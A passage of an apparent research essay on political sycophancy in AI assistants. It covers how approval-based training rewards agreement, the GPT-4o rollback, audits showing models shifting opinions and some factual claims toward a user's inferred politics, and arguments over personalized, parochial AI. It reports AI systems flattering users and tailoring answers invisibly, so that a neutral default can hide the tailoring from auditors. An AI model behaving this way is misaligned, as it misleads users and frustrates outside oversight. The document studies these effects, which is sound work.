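*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) helped establish that sycophancy is a general tendency of AI assistants. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) credits it with showing that assistants shift their free-form answers toward views the user has stated.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, uses that work to explain the cause. In preference training, people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. People tend to rank agreeable answers higher, so training the assistant to get high scores from the second model teaches it to agree.

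Training of this kind can also teach a model to notice who is asking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of users lean left and half lean right, and that each user picks the answer that fits his politics 60% of the time when he compares it with one that doesn't. A model that always gives the left-wing answer wins 60% of comparisons with left-leaning users and 40% with right-leaning ones, or 50% overall. A model that guesses the user's side correctly with probability p wins

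0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

of its comparisons. That is 55% if it guesses correctly three times in four, and 59% if it is right 95% of the time. Any guess better than chance raises its score, so training favors a model that picks up political cues, even if nobody labels users by party. Memory raises p, because an assistant that has a record of last month's argument about gun control has more to go on than the wording of today's question.

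The calculation depends on users preferring answers that agree with them. If they prefer balance, as respondents did in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, training on their ratings would reward the same neutral answer for everyone. The result also depends on who rates the answers. Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions and may not share the askers' politics, whereas a thumbs-up in an app comes from the user the answer agreed with.

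### The GPT-4o update

Such ratings can make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company recognized the problem by Sunday, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

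The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment over the testers'. User approval was not all that mattered to the company, however. It withdrew the update within days, as users and researchers complained, and promised to block future releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

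The episode shows that ratings can push a model toward agreement, but that a company may decide the result is bad for its product. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the flattery was easy to notice, and an assistant that agreed with people only about politics, in measured language, might have drawn few complaints.

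In a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

### When users state their politics

A simple way to test for political tailoring is to tell a model the user's politics and see whether its answers change. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, April 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts contained only the question, and others began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table gives the range across the six models.

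| The person asking | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No identity stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Telling a model that the user was a conservative moved this share by 28 to 62 percentage points and put all six models on the Republican side. By another measure, which compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread among voters, the models moved about eight times as far right for the conservative as left for the progressive. They had less room to move left because they started closer to Democrats.

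Another explanation, from Törnberg and Schimmel, is that the models already assume a left-leaning audience. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model which answer the user wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. In a separate test, 94% of responses described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

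The models may have taken the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think this can't be the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). But imitation would produce the same pattern, because if every model imitated a conservative equally well, they would all end up in about the same place, and those that started further left would move further. So the experiment doesn't cleanly separate tailoring that the user requested from tailoring that the model inferred.

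Models also respond differently to a political label than to an opinion. Fu and colleagues gave 13 models news items about 450 policy dilemmas, along with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion with no label, or both. Some models shifted more in response to labels and others to opinions, and a model's sensitivity to one didn't predict its sensitivity to the other. Combining a label and an opinion generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. An audit that uses only party labels can therefore miss models that react to what users say about an issue.

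### When users only discuss an issue

In a preregistered 2026 audit of six assistants, Timoneda imitated the way people reveal their politics in ordinary conversation. Over seven messages, a scripted user gradually revealed a view on abortion, which varied between conversations from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The audit covered 7,500 conversations on abortion and four other topics.

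| Assistant | Declined to take a position on abortion | Lowest and highest average score, by type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average (65 answers) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No answers |

The scores count only answers that took a position, so for every assistant except GPT they are based on a minority of replies. DeepSeek's answers still cover almost the whole scale. Claude differed mainly in how often it took a position, which it did in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and 3% of its replies to everyone else.

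Assistants that declined to answer direct questions had sometimes shown a political leaning earlier in the conversation. When users summed up their views before asking anything, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. DeepSeek then declined about three quarters of the direct questions, so a test that recorded only its responses to those questions would have missed much of the tailoring.

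Timoneda also had users talk about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six assistants moved toward the user's opinion, including Claude and Gemma. These two can therefore tailor their answers, so their restraint on abortion must come from how their developers trained or instructed them, whether or not anyone intended to treat abortion differently.

For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, and argue with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters never named their ideology. Each ended the conversation with one code word if it thought it had won the chatbot over and another if it had given up. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward endorsing the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

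This figure probably overstates how much the chatbots changed their opinions to suit each user. The simulated user judged whether the chatbot agreed with it, and many of the characters' views were compatible. For example, a chatbot with one consistent opinion could agree with both the mainstream conservative, who argued that public health authorities had damaged trust through inconsistent messages, and the mainstream liberal, who argued that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

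### Facts move less than opinions

To get around this problem, Bisbee and colleagues asked the same factual questions at the end of every conversation. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly said no to centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time, but to the populist right-wing character only about 60–70% of the time. Its softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. It said no to nearly every character who asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and its answer about the main cause of global warming didn't vary with the user's politics either.

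On climate change, four of the six assistants in Timoneda's audit also gave strong skeptics and strong believers nearly the same answers, within 0.2 points of each other on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Gemma declined to take a position in nearly half of its replies to skeptics. Grok averaged 6.78 for strong skeptics and 8.35 for strong believers, and it sided outright with skeptics in about a quarter of its answers to them. All six assistants condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it.

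Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots tailor facts where they have room to hedge without spreading obvious misinformation. The question of how much a foreigner's interests should count leaves plenty of room to hedge, so by this account chatbots should treat it more like abortion than like vaccines. The audits hardly test this. In the conversations about immigration, the mainstream liberal argued that immigrants benefit the US economy and culture, and the mainstream conservative argued that illegal immigration strains services and wages. An assistant could agree with either without considering what the immigrants themselves stood to gain or lose.

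### Memory and unrelated questions

Memory lets tailoring continue after a conversation ends. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with three new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. They gave ChatGPT four typically Republican or typically Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. In one version, they typed the opinions into the custom instructions, a box where users tell ChatGPT about themselves. In the other, they chatted until ChatGPT saved the opinions to memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new session.

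The answers varied with the user's stated opinions in similar ways under both methods. The Republican profile got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the Democratic profile got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". Answers to an account with no stated opinions most resembled those to the Democratic profile that used custom instructions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test had eight questions and every answer involved some randomness, and it mostly shows differences in emphasis.

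It was hard to predict what ChatGPT would save to memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their statements up to ten times without ChatGPT saving anything. ChatGPT saved the Democratic view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, but it then saved support for diversity programs and gun control after one message each. Users might not know which of their remarks will affect later answers.

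Timoneda found less carry-over between topics. After each conversation about abortion, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, and only Grok's answers followed the user's view on abortion. The other five assistants had enough information to tailor their answers, since all six could correctly place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the model Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested, and its users had revealed one opinion rather than four.

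### Where the audits disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides for conservative users in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly declined to take a position in Timoneda's. The difference could come from the models or from the tests, since Törnberg and Schimmel told models to reply with a single letter and Timoneda let them respond without taking a position. People usually ask about politics in their own words, so Timoneda's test is closer to what they would see.

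GPT-5.5's answers on abortion moved roughly as far left as right, without the large rightward tilt that Törnberg and Schimmel found. Its first answers averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, and its averages for different users ranged from about 2.0 points below that to 1.6 points above. Timoneda still considers the treatment unequal, because liberals got strongly liberal answers while strong conservatives got a compromise.

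The results for Grok conflict most sharply. Bisbee and colleagues found that it agreed with both sides and, if anything, less with conservatives. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 moved only toward conservatives. A change of version could explain this, because Grok 3 adapted to both sides when Timoneda ran the same script on it in February 2026. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 was giving liberals answers near or below the midpoint.

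### Simulated and real users

All of these audits used simulated users. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, which makes tailoring easier, so they treat their estimates as an upper limit. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but an assistant with memory may have stored two years of a real customer's remarks, far more than any simulated user supplied.

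Bisbee and colleagues also analyzed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with earlier versions of ChatGPT. They used 60 pairs of terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", to score both the user's and ChatGPT's language from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They excluded conversations where the user had asked for a particular viewpoint. For each one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32. The rise was 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same user, so ChatGPT was following the user's language in each conversation and not just a fixed trait of the user.

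This is the only evidence here from real users, and it concerns word choice. ChatGPT may repeat a person's term to be clear, without adopting the opinion behind it. WildChat's users are also unusual. In several hundred thousand conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only three people who called themselves conservative. The audits with simulated users show how assistants respond to plain political cues, but nobody has measured how many real conversations contain cues that plain.

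### Why a neutral default can hide tailoring

A journalist can test a partisan assistant and publish its answers because every customer gets much the same ones, but a personalized assistant has no single set of answers to publish. Timoneda points out that the differences show up only when conversations are compared, so no user can see them in her own. For example, someone whose question the assistant declines can't tell that it answered the same question for someone else.

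Testing a new account with no history doesn't solve this, because it shows only the model's default answers. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, even those answers partly reflect how a model responds to users who appear to be researchers. Testing many kinds of user and averaging the results can be just as misleading. An assistant whose answers score 9 with liberal users and 1 with conservative users averages 5, the same as one that gives everybody a balanced answer. When Timoneda counted refusals as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, although Grok 4.3 had stopped adapting to liberals.

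Companies' published commitments don't rule out a system that answers each user differently. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to have an agenda, and Anthropic publishes a score for even-handedness. According to Timoneda, neither document covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu note that OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects or combines memories from past chats. A company could accurately report that its default is neutral while its product tells many customers what they like to hear. The company wouldn't have to plan this, because training on approval can produce it.

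A company whose AI system answers each user differently could advertise neutrality to businesses and governments and still gain any customers who choose it because it agrees with them in private. Its main risk is that customers will compare their answers, or that auditors will compare the answers given to accounts that differ only in their politics. Auditors would have to repeat the test with every release and keep the results. For example, outsiders can no longer query Grok 3, so Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only by using saved conversations from February.

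## The case for AI that follows each user's values

The audits show that assistants tailor some of their answers to the user, but not that this is wrong. A person who hires a lawyer or consults a rabbi expects advice suited to her aims or her faith, and few people would want one company to settle moral questions for everyone who uses its product. The case for tailoring is strongest when the user knows about it and wants it, and tailoring is hard to defend when she doesn't know about it. Defenders appeal to the user's autonomy, the independence of moral communities, and the benefits of competition.

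### Advice from the user's own values

In 2018, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", which would help a person reason from their own values. One reason to want one is that very few people set the values of ordinary assistants, which hundreds of millions of people use. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) criticize a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines the developers wrote.

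Developers have also built advisers that follow a chosen creed or thinker. Father Justin is a chatbot that discusses Catholic theology, and DigiDan is a model trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In one study, Dennett's readers couldn't reliably tell DigiDan's answers from his. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) argues that an adviser fitted to the individual would be better than either. Someone who is still deciding whether to be a utilitarian has no good reason to pick the utilitarian adviser over its rivals. General principles also offer little guidance on choices that depend on a person's history, such as how to care for a dying parent. If the user comes to doubt the creed, an adviser with fixed values can only keep defending it.

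A personalized adviser has a different difficulty, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a user who hopes to become a vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish a generous host has cooked for her. If she wants to eat it, the adviser has to work out whether she is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind about meat. It would keep her from growing if it always held her to her original values, but if it just followed her latest wish, it would approve every lapse.

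Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out gaps between what the user says she values, the kind of person she hopes to be, and what she does. The adviser accepts a radical change of values only for radical reasons, but it leaves the decision to her.

Co-reasoning could make some people less parochial. Some Ipsos respondents supported both a right to refuge and closed borders, and a co-reasoning adviser would ask them how they reconcile the two. But it would have much less basis for challenging someone whose parochial values are consistent, since it argues from values the person already holds or hopes to hold.

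Respect for autonomy supports a personalized adviser that challenges its user, but such an adviser might sell badly. Lang imagines personalized advisers as products that people choose to buy, and in Naveed and Fain's experiment, people gave their lowest ratings to the assistant that held its position when they disagreed.

### Advice from a tradition

In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd argues that communities should have the main role in deciding what AI values. "Amistics" is the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. The word comes from the Amish, who weigh each invention, from roller skates to power tools, against their rule of life. Boyd wants other communities to make choices about AI just as deliberately.

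He objects to companies that claim to speak for all of humanity, and he tests this objection against what he considers the best attempt. With funding from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute had a chatbot interview 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer hard moral questions, such as a Christian girl's question about having an abortion. The chatbot condensed their answers into short statements of values, and participants voted on which value was wiser in a given situation. Although many saw another value win, 89% agreed that the process had treated their own fairly.

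Boyd replies, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, that whoever decides which options people vote on still holds the power. In one of the institute's sample conversations, a parent says his son is bored at school and hates taking Ritalin. The model responds with a question about what a good school day would look like for the boy. Boyd might tell a friend in that position to take his son out of the school, and he doubts that OpenAI would put up with the criticism it would get if ChatGPT gave that advice.

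He proposes building several AIs, each expressing the wisdom of one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, and having them discuss contentious questions with one another under human guidance. A chatbot would not answer certain moral questions until it knew which tradition the user wanted the answer from. This kind of tailoring is done openly, and it doesn't have to be parochial. For example, a Catholic assistant that followed Pope Francis on refugees would be more impartial than many voters.

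But Boyd's argument conflicts with Lang's. Boyd observes that parents find it easier to refuse a child a smartphone when the child's friends don't have one. An assistant that adapted to each member of a community would weaken shared rules such as a ban on smartphones, while an assistant that upheld them would be the fixed adviser that Lang criticizes. Boyd's proposal is closer to partisan AI than to personalization, since everyone who chose a given tradition would get the same values.

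Boyd also doesn't leave every decision to communities. He wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which would have to bind people whose traditions permit them. This exception makes sense because a weapon's victims usually belong to another community. But refugees turned away at a border also come from outside the community that rejects them, so the same reasoning applies to much of what worries critics of parochial AI.

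### Competition for a single user

Neither argument explains why a company with its own goals would give users good advice. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how competition could make it do so. In the paper's example, a doctor consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drug. If every relevant drug maker takes part, their biases cancel out, so the average of the companies' goals matches the doctor's.

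The version of their game closest to today's market has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI replies to anything the user might write. This represents training and releasing a model.
2. The user compares the AIs and picks the one that would serve her best.
3. She talks to it, learns something about the state of the world, and acts.
4. She and all the providers, including those she didn't pick, get payoffs that depend on her action and the state of the world.

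Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. The main assumption is that some set of weights wᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, the user's goals lie within ε of a weighted mix of the providers' goals, even if no single provider shares them. The theorem says that in every Nash equilibrium, meaning a situation where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider.

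Suppose each user has to support one of four spending plans but can't tell the plans apart without an AI's help. Provider A gives 0.8 weight to benefits at home and 0.2 to benefits abroad, and provider B does the reverse. One user weighs the two equally, and another gives 0.9 to home and 0.1 to abroad.

| Plan | Benefit at home | Benefit abroad | Provider A | Provider B | User at (0.5, 0.5) | User at (0.9, 0.1) |
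|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at home | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mostly at home | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Shared | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All abroad | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The user at (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the providers, so her payoff is always the average of theirs. Suppose provider A persuades her to support "Mostly at home", its favorite. She gets 0.70 and provider B gets 0.58. If provider B then offers to identify the "Shared" plan, she switches to it, and she and provider B each get 0.75. Whenever she gets less than 0.75, the providers' average is also below 0.75, so at least one of them would gain by helping her find the plan she wants.

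The user at (0.9, 0.1) is outside the range. No mix of the two providers puts more than 0.8 on home, so the closest mix misses her goals by up to ε = 0.1, and the theorem only limits her loss to 0.2. She wants "All at home", but both providers prefer "Mostly at home". If both recommend "Mostly at home", neither gains by telling her about "All at home", and she can end up with 0.86 instead of 0.90.

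Collina and colleagues checked how often real opinions fall within such a range. They compared individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys with those of nine language models. A weighted combination of the models matched a person's answers better than the best single model did. They also had 100 AI personas judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best combination of personas had about 52% less squared error than the best single persona, but the judgments they were compared with came from another prompted model standing in for a human.

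They call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that the user correctly interprets what the AIs tell her and makes the best use of it, whereas real users can mistake flattery for objective advice. It also assumes that she wants information only to act on it. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of slanted news, by contrast, readers pay to have their beliefs confirmed. The theorem therefore supports AI that helps people pursue their own goals, but not AI that tells them what they like to hear.

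### Competition for many users

With many users, the result depends on whether providers can treat them differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares a personalized game, in which each provider can set a separate conversation rule for each user, with an anonymous game, in which all users face the same rule.

Their basic condition has two parts. Each provider's payoff must be roughly a weighted sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, so that what it wants from one user doesn't depend on what another does. Each user's payoff must also be roughly a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. In symbols, with Fⱼᵢ for the part of provider j's payoff that depends on user i:

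Uⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ and uᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cᵢ

If the condition holds, then in every equilibrium of the personalized game, each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. Her shortfall is at most 2ε_U + 2ε_P·Σⱼ(wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ), where ε_U and ε_P are the approximation errors for users and providers. The last term grows when the providers whose goals resemble hers care little about what she does. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, and a new user with unusual preferences can't weaken the guarantee for the others.

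Without personalization, the same condition guarantees almost nothing. In Collina and colleagues' counterexample, two users need the same fact and should do nothing without it. With one choice of numbers, provider 1 gets a utility of 1/3 if user 1 acts on the fact and 2/3 if user 2 does nothing. For provider 2, the users' roles are reversed. If each provider has to tell both users the same thing, it gets only 1/3 by revealing the fact and 2/3 by staying silent, so both stay silent and neither user learns anything.

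With personalization, provider 1 can tell user 1 the fact and withhold it from user 2, and provider 2 can do the reverse. Both users then learn the fact, and each provider earns 1/3. Both providers would earn more if neither could personalize, but each would lose out by holding back while the other personalizes. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in economics, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their profits.

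A shared AI can still serve everyone if some providers' payoffs are weighted sums of the users' payoffs, so that these providers gain when users do well. There must also be either a rule that is best for all users, such as telling them everything, or enough time in the conversation to ask each user what she needs. In tests that used survey answers from groups of Americans as the users and language models as the providers, this stronger payoff condition was harder to meet than the weaker one, with a fitting error about 30–40% larger. Of the political groups, very conservative people matched the models' views least well, even under the weaker condition, so the theory's guarantee is weakest for them.

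### People who are not users

These results measure success by the user's own preferences. In the game with many users, each user's payoff depends only on her own action and the state of the world, so no user can hurt another. The game also leaves out people who don't use AI. A parochial user who gets what she wants therefore counts as a success, however much outsiders lose.

Suppose a third provider, which cares only about benefits at home, enters the market for spending advice. The user at (0.9, 0.1) is now halfway between it and provider A, so the theorem guarantees her the "All at home" plan. Her payoff rises from 0.86 to 0.90, while the benefit abroad falls from 0.50 to 0. Under the theory, this is an improvement, even though the average benefit falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when both groups count equally.

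Before the third provider arrived, people abroad had some protection because both companies cared about them more than the user did. Competition removed that protection, which supports Barnett's expectation that developers' own morals will matter less than what customers want. The result that Collina and colleagues count as success is also close to what premise 4 of the larger argument predicts, because AI values come to follow each user's.

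Defenders of tailoring can answer that the theorem applies just as well to users who count everyone equally as to parochial ones, and that a well-informed parochial user will at least not harm outsiders without some gain at home. If a fifth plan offered 1.00 at home and 0.50 abroad, the user at (0.9, 0.1) would want to know about it and would choose it. But with those weights she would also give up nearly nine units of benefit abroad to gain one at home.

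Another answer is that public institutions should protect outsiders, just as a lawyer argues for her client and leaves it to the court to protect everyone else. But this works best when the other side has a lawyer too, and some outsiders lack similar representation. Foreigners can't vote in the elections that decide how a country treats them, and animals and future people can't vote at all.

A more serious reply is that someone has to decide when outsiders' interests override the user's wishes. If an AI company decides, it gains the power over other people's morality that the autonomy argument warns against, and may use it badly. But this is a reason to be careful about who sets the limits, and a society could set some of them by law.

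### Limits on personalization

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, in which a lower tier can't permit what a higher one forbids. At the top, the law rules out severe harms for every provider. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, which may differ from its rivals'. Users can then personalize whatever those limits allow.

The table applies these tiers to harms to third parties. Kirk and colleagues give examples rather than a full list, so some entries are inferences.

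| Limit | Costs to third parties it would catch | Costs it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Incitement to genocide, child abuse material, and other harms from illegal content | Lawful advice that gives outsiders' interests little or no weight |
| Company rules | Racist or extremist personas, or misogynistic comments for posting online, if the company chooses to ban them | The same requests at a company with looser rules, and politely worded parochial advice |
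| User's free choice | None, unless the user cares about the people affected | Any harm that the other two tiers allow |

The limits work best against hateful or dangerous language. But most of the harm that parochial AI might do would come from users' lawful choices about how to vote, donate and shop, made after calm advice that no content filter would flag. For example, an assistant that recommended "All at home" would break no law and probably no company's rules.

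Competition also weakens the middle tier. Kirk and colleagues expect one developer to allow far-right or far-left values and another to allow only centrist ones, so a user who dislikes one company's limits can go elsewhere. A company that had its assistant give foreigners more weight than its customers give them would be in the same position as providers A and B when the third provider arrived. Laws bind every company in a country, but legislators answer to citizens, who may be as parochial as the companies' customers.

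A narrower rule would let an assistant follow the user's values in its recommendations but require it to tell her how each option affects other people. None of the three arguments for tailoring justifies hiding these effects. A person can't reason well from her own values without knowing what her choices do, and in Collina and colleagues' model she benefits from learning the facts. Training on users' approval may not produce an assistant that follows this rule, since Cheng and colleagues found that the supportive chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel.

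Under this rule, the user at (0.9, 0.1) would learn that "Mostly at home" leaves people at home 0.10 worse off and people abroad 0.50 better off than "All at home". With her current weights, she would still choose "All at home". She would switch only if she gave people abroad more than a sixth of the total weight.

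## Whether tailored AI holds parochial values in place

When a user gives little weight to people abroad, her tailored assistant's recommendations do too. How much this harms outsiders depends partly on how long she keeps her values. According to premise 5, AI that follows existing values holds parochial ones in place. Parochial values can last for reasons unrelated to AI, so the premise needs evidence that people keep them longer with a tailored assistant than with an impartial one or none at all.

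### Whether parochialism can change

Some writers, whom the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call evolutionary conservatives, think evolution limits how far moral concern can spread. In this view, human morality evolved because it helped members of small groups cooperate with each other and compete with other groups, so loyalty to one's own group is part of human nature. People may praise equal concern for strangers, but they won't keep it up once it requires much sacrifice.

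Buchanan and Powell reply in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They accept that people evolved a readiness to exclude outsiders, but they argue that its strength depends on conditions. It grows where people face, or believe they face, threats from other groups, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. In safer conditions it can recede. Exclusion would work like the protective spines that some water fleas grow only when they detect chemical traces of predators. This would explain how concern for outsiders could spread as far as it has. That progress isn't secure, though, because a leader can revive exclusion by persuading people that outsiders are dangerous, even if the danger is imaginary.

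If evolutionary conservatives are right, an AI that repeats a group's values back to it makes little difference, because the group would have kept its loyalties anyway, and an impartial AI would do little to change them. If Buchanan and Powell are right, the effect depends on what the AI repeats. An assistant that tells a nationalist that his compatriots come first repeats a loyalty he already has. If it also tells him that refugees bring crime and disease, it adds to the sense of threat that strengthens exclusion.

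In Buchanan and Powell's view, tailored claims about danger may do more harm than tailored moral opinions. The audits are somewhat reassuring because assistants adjusted their factual claims less than their opinions. But ChatGPT was less ready to deny that illegal immigrants vote in large numbers when the simulated user was a right-wing populist.

### Reinforcing, freezing and removing influences

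A tailored assistant could help a parochial view last in three ways. It could make a person hold the view more strongly, or discourage her from making a change she would otherwise make. She could also consult it instead of someone who would have challenged her.

Made-up numbers illustrate how these effects differ. A person scores 0 if she counts outsiders' interests equally and 1 if she ignores them. She starts at 0.8, and each round she moves 5% of the way from her current position to the assistant's. In the last column, other influences such as friends and news also pull her 2% of the way toward 0 each round.

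| Assistant | Her position after 20 rounds, no other influences | With other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Exact mirror of her current view | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Overstates her current view by 10% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Fixed at her original view of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Exact mirror that displaces half of the other influences | – | 0.65 |

An assistant that exactly mirrors a user's values has the same effect on them as no assistant. The user stays at 0.8 only if nothing else influences her, so mirroring doesn't hold anyone's values in place while other influences remain. An impartial assistant, however, would change her values substantially.

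The last three rows show reinforcing, freezing and removing an influence. With these numbers, an assistant that exaggerates her view does slightly less to preserve it than one that never updates its picture of her or one that replaces half of her other influences. Other numbers would change the order, but the example shows why measuring whether an assistant makes people more extreme isn't enough to test premise 5.

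### An assistant with an old picture of its user

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study freezing with a mathematical model. They work at Google DeepMind, and their model describes people who each have a personal assistant. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. Leaving out social influence and random variation, each step changes V and M as follows:

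change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user moves toward the assistant's picture of her at rate α and adapts to her conditions at rate w, while the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If the picture is always current, M equals V and the assistant exerts no pull, as with the exact mirror. If it is out of date, the assistant pulls her back toward who she used to be.

When conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing them by

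(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, the lag is v/w. At the model's standard settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant learned ten times as fast, it would lengthen the lag by only 10%.

The same equations show how long a user takes to get halfway to her new best values after a sudden change, when w has its standard value of 0.05.

| Assistant | Steps to close half the gap |
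|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Standard influence, slow updating (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 25 |
| Strong influence, slow updating (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 80 |
| Strong influence, fast updating (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 27 |

Tomašev and colleagues describe the slow cases as value lock-in. But in these equations, the user eventually catches up as long as she and the assistant both keep learning. The model therefore better supports a long delay than a permanent lock-in. Nobody knows how long one step is in real life, or how large α is for real users.

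The delay could be longer if laws and customs follow what people already value. When users hold on to old values, institutions change more slowly, which gives users less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. For example, if institutions and people respond to each other equally fast, society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With assistants at the standard settings, the speed falls to a third.

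Users may not notice if tailored AI holds their parochial values in place. In the model, a person uses her assistant less when it misjudges her values, but not when her values and the assistant's are both outdated. Sycophancy makes this worse because it also hides the misjudgments.

Slowing change in a user's values isn't always bad. E stands for the values that are advantageous in current conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that those values are morally better. If a war or an epidemic made hostility to foreigners advantageous, an assistant with an old profile of a tolerant user would slow her turn against them. If Buchanan and Powell are right about threats, inclusive values most need protection in those conditions. An assistant that freezes values preserves whatever values the user had when it formed its profile of her, so it favors parochialism only to the extent that she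 was parochial then.

### Certainty without discovery

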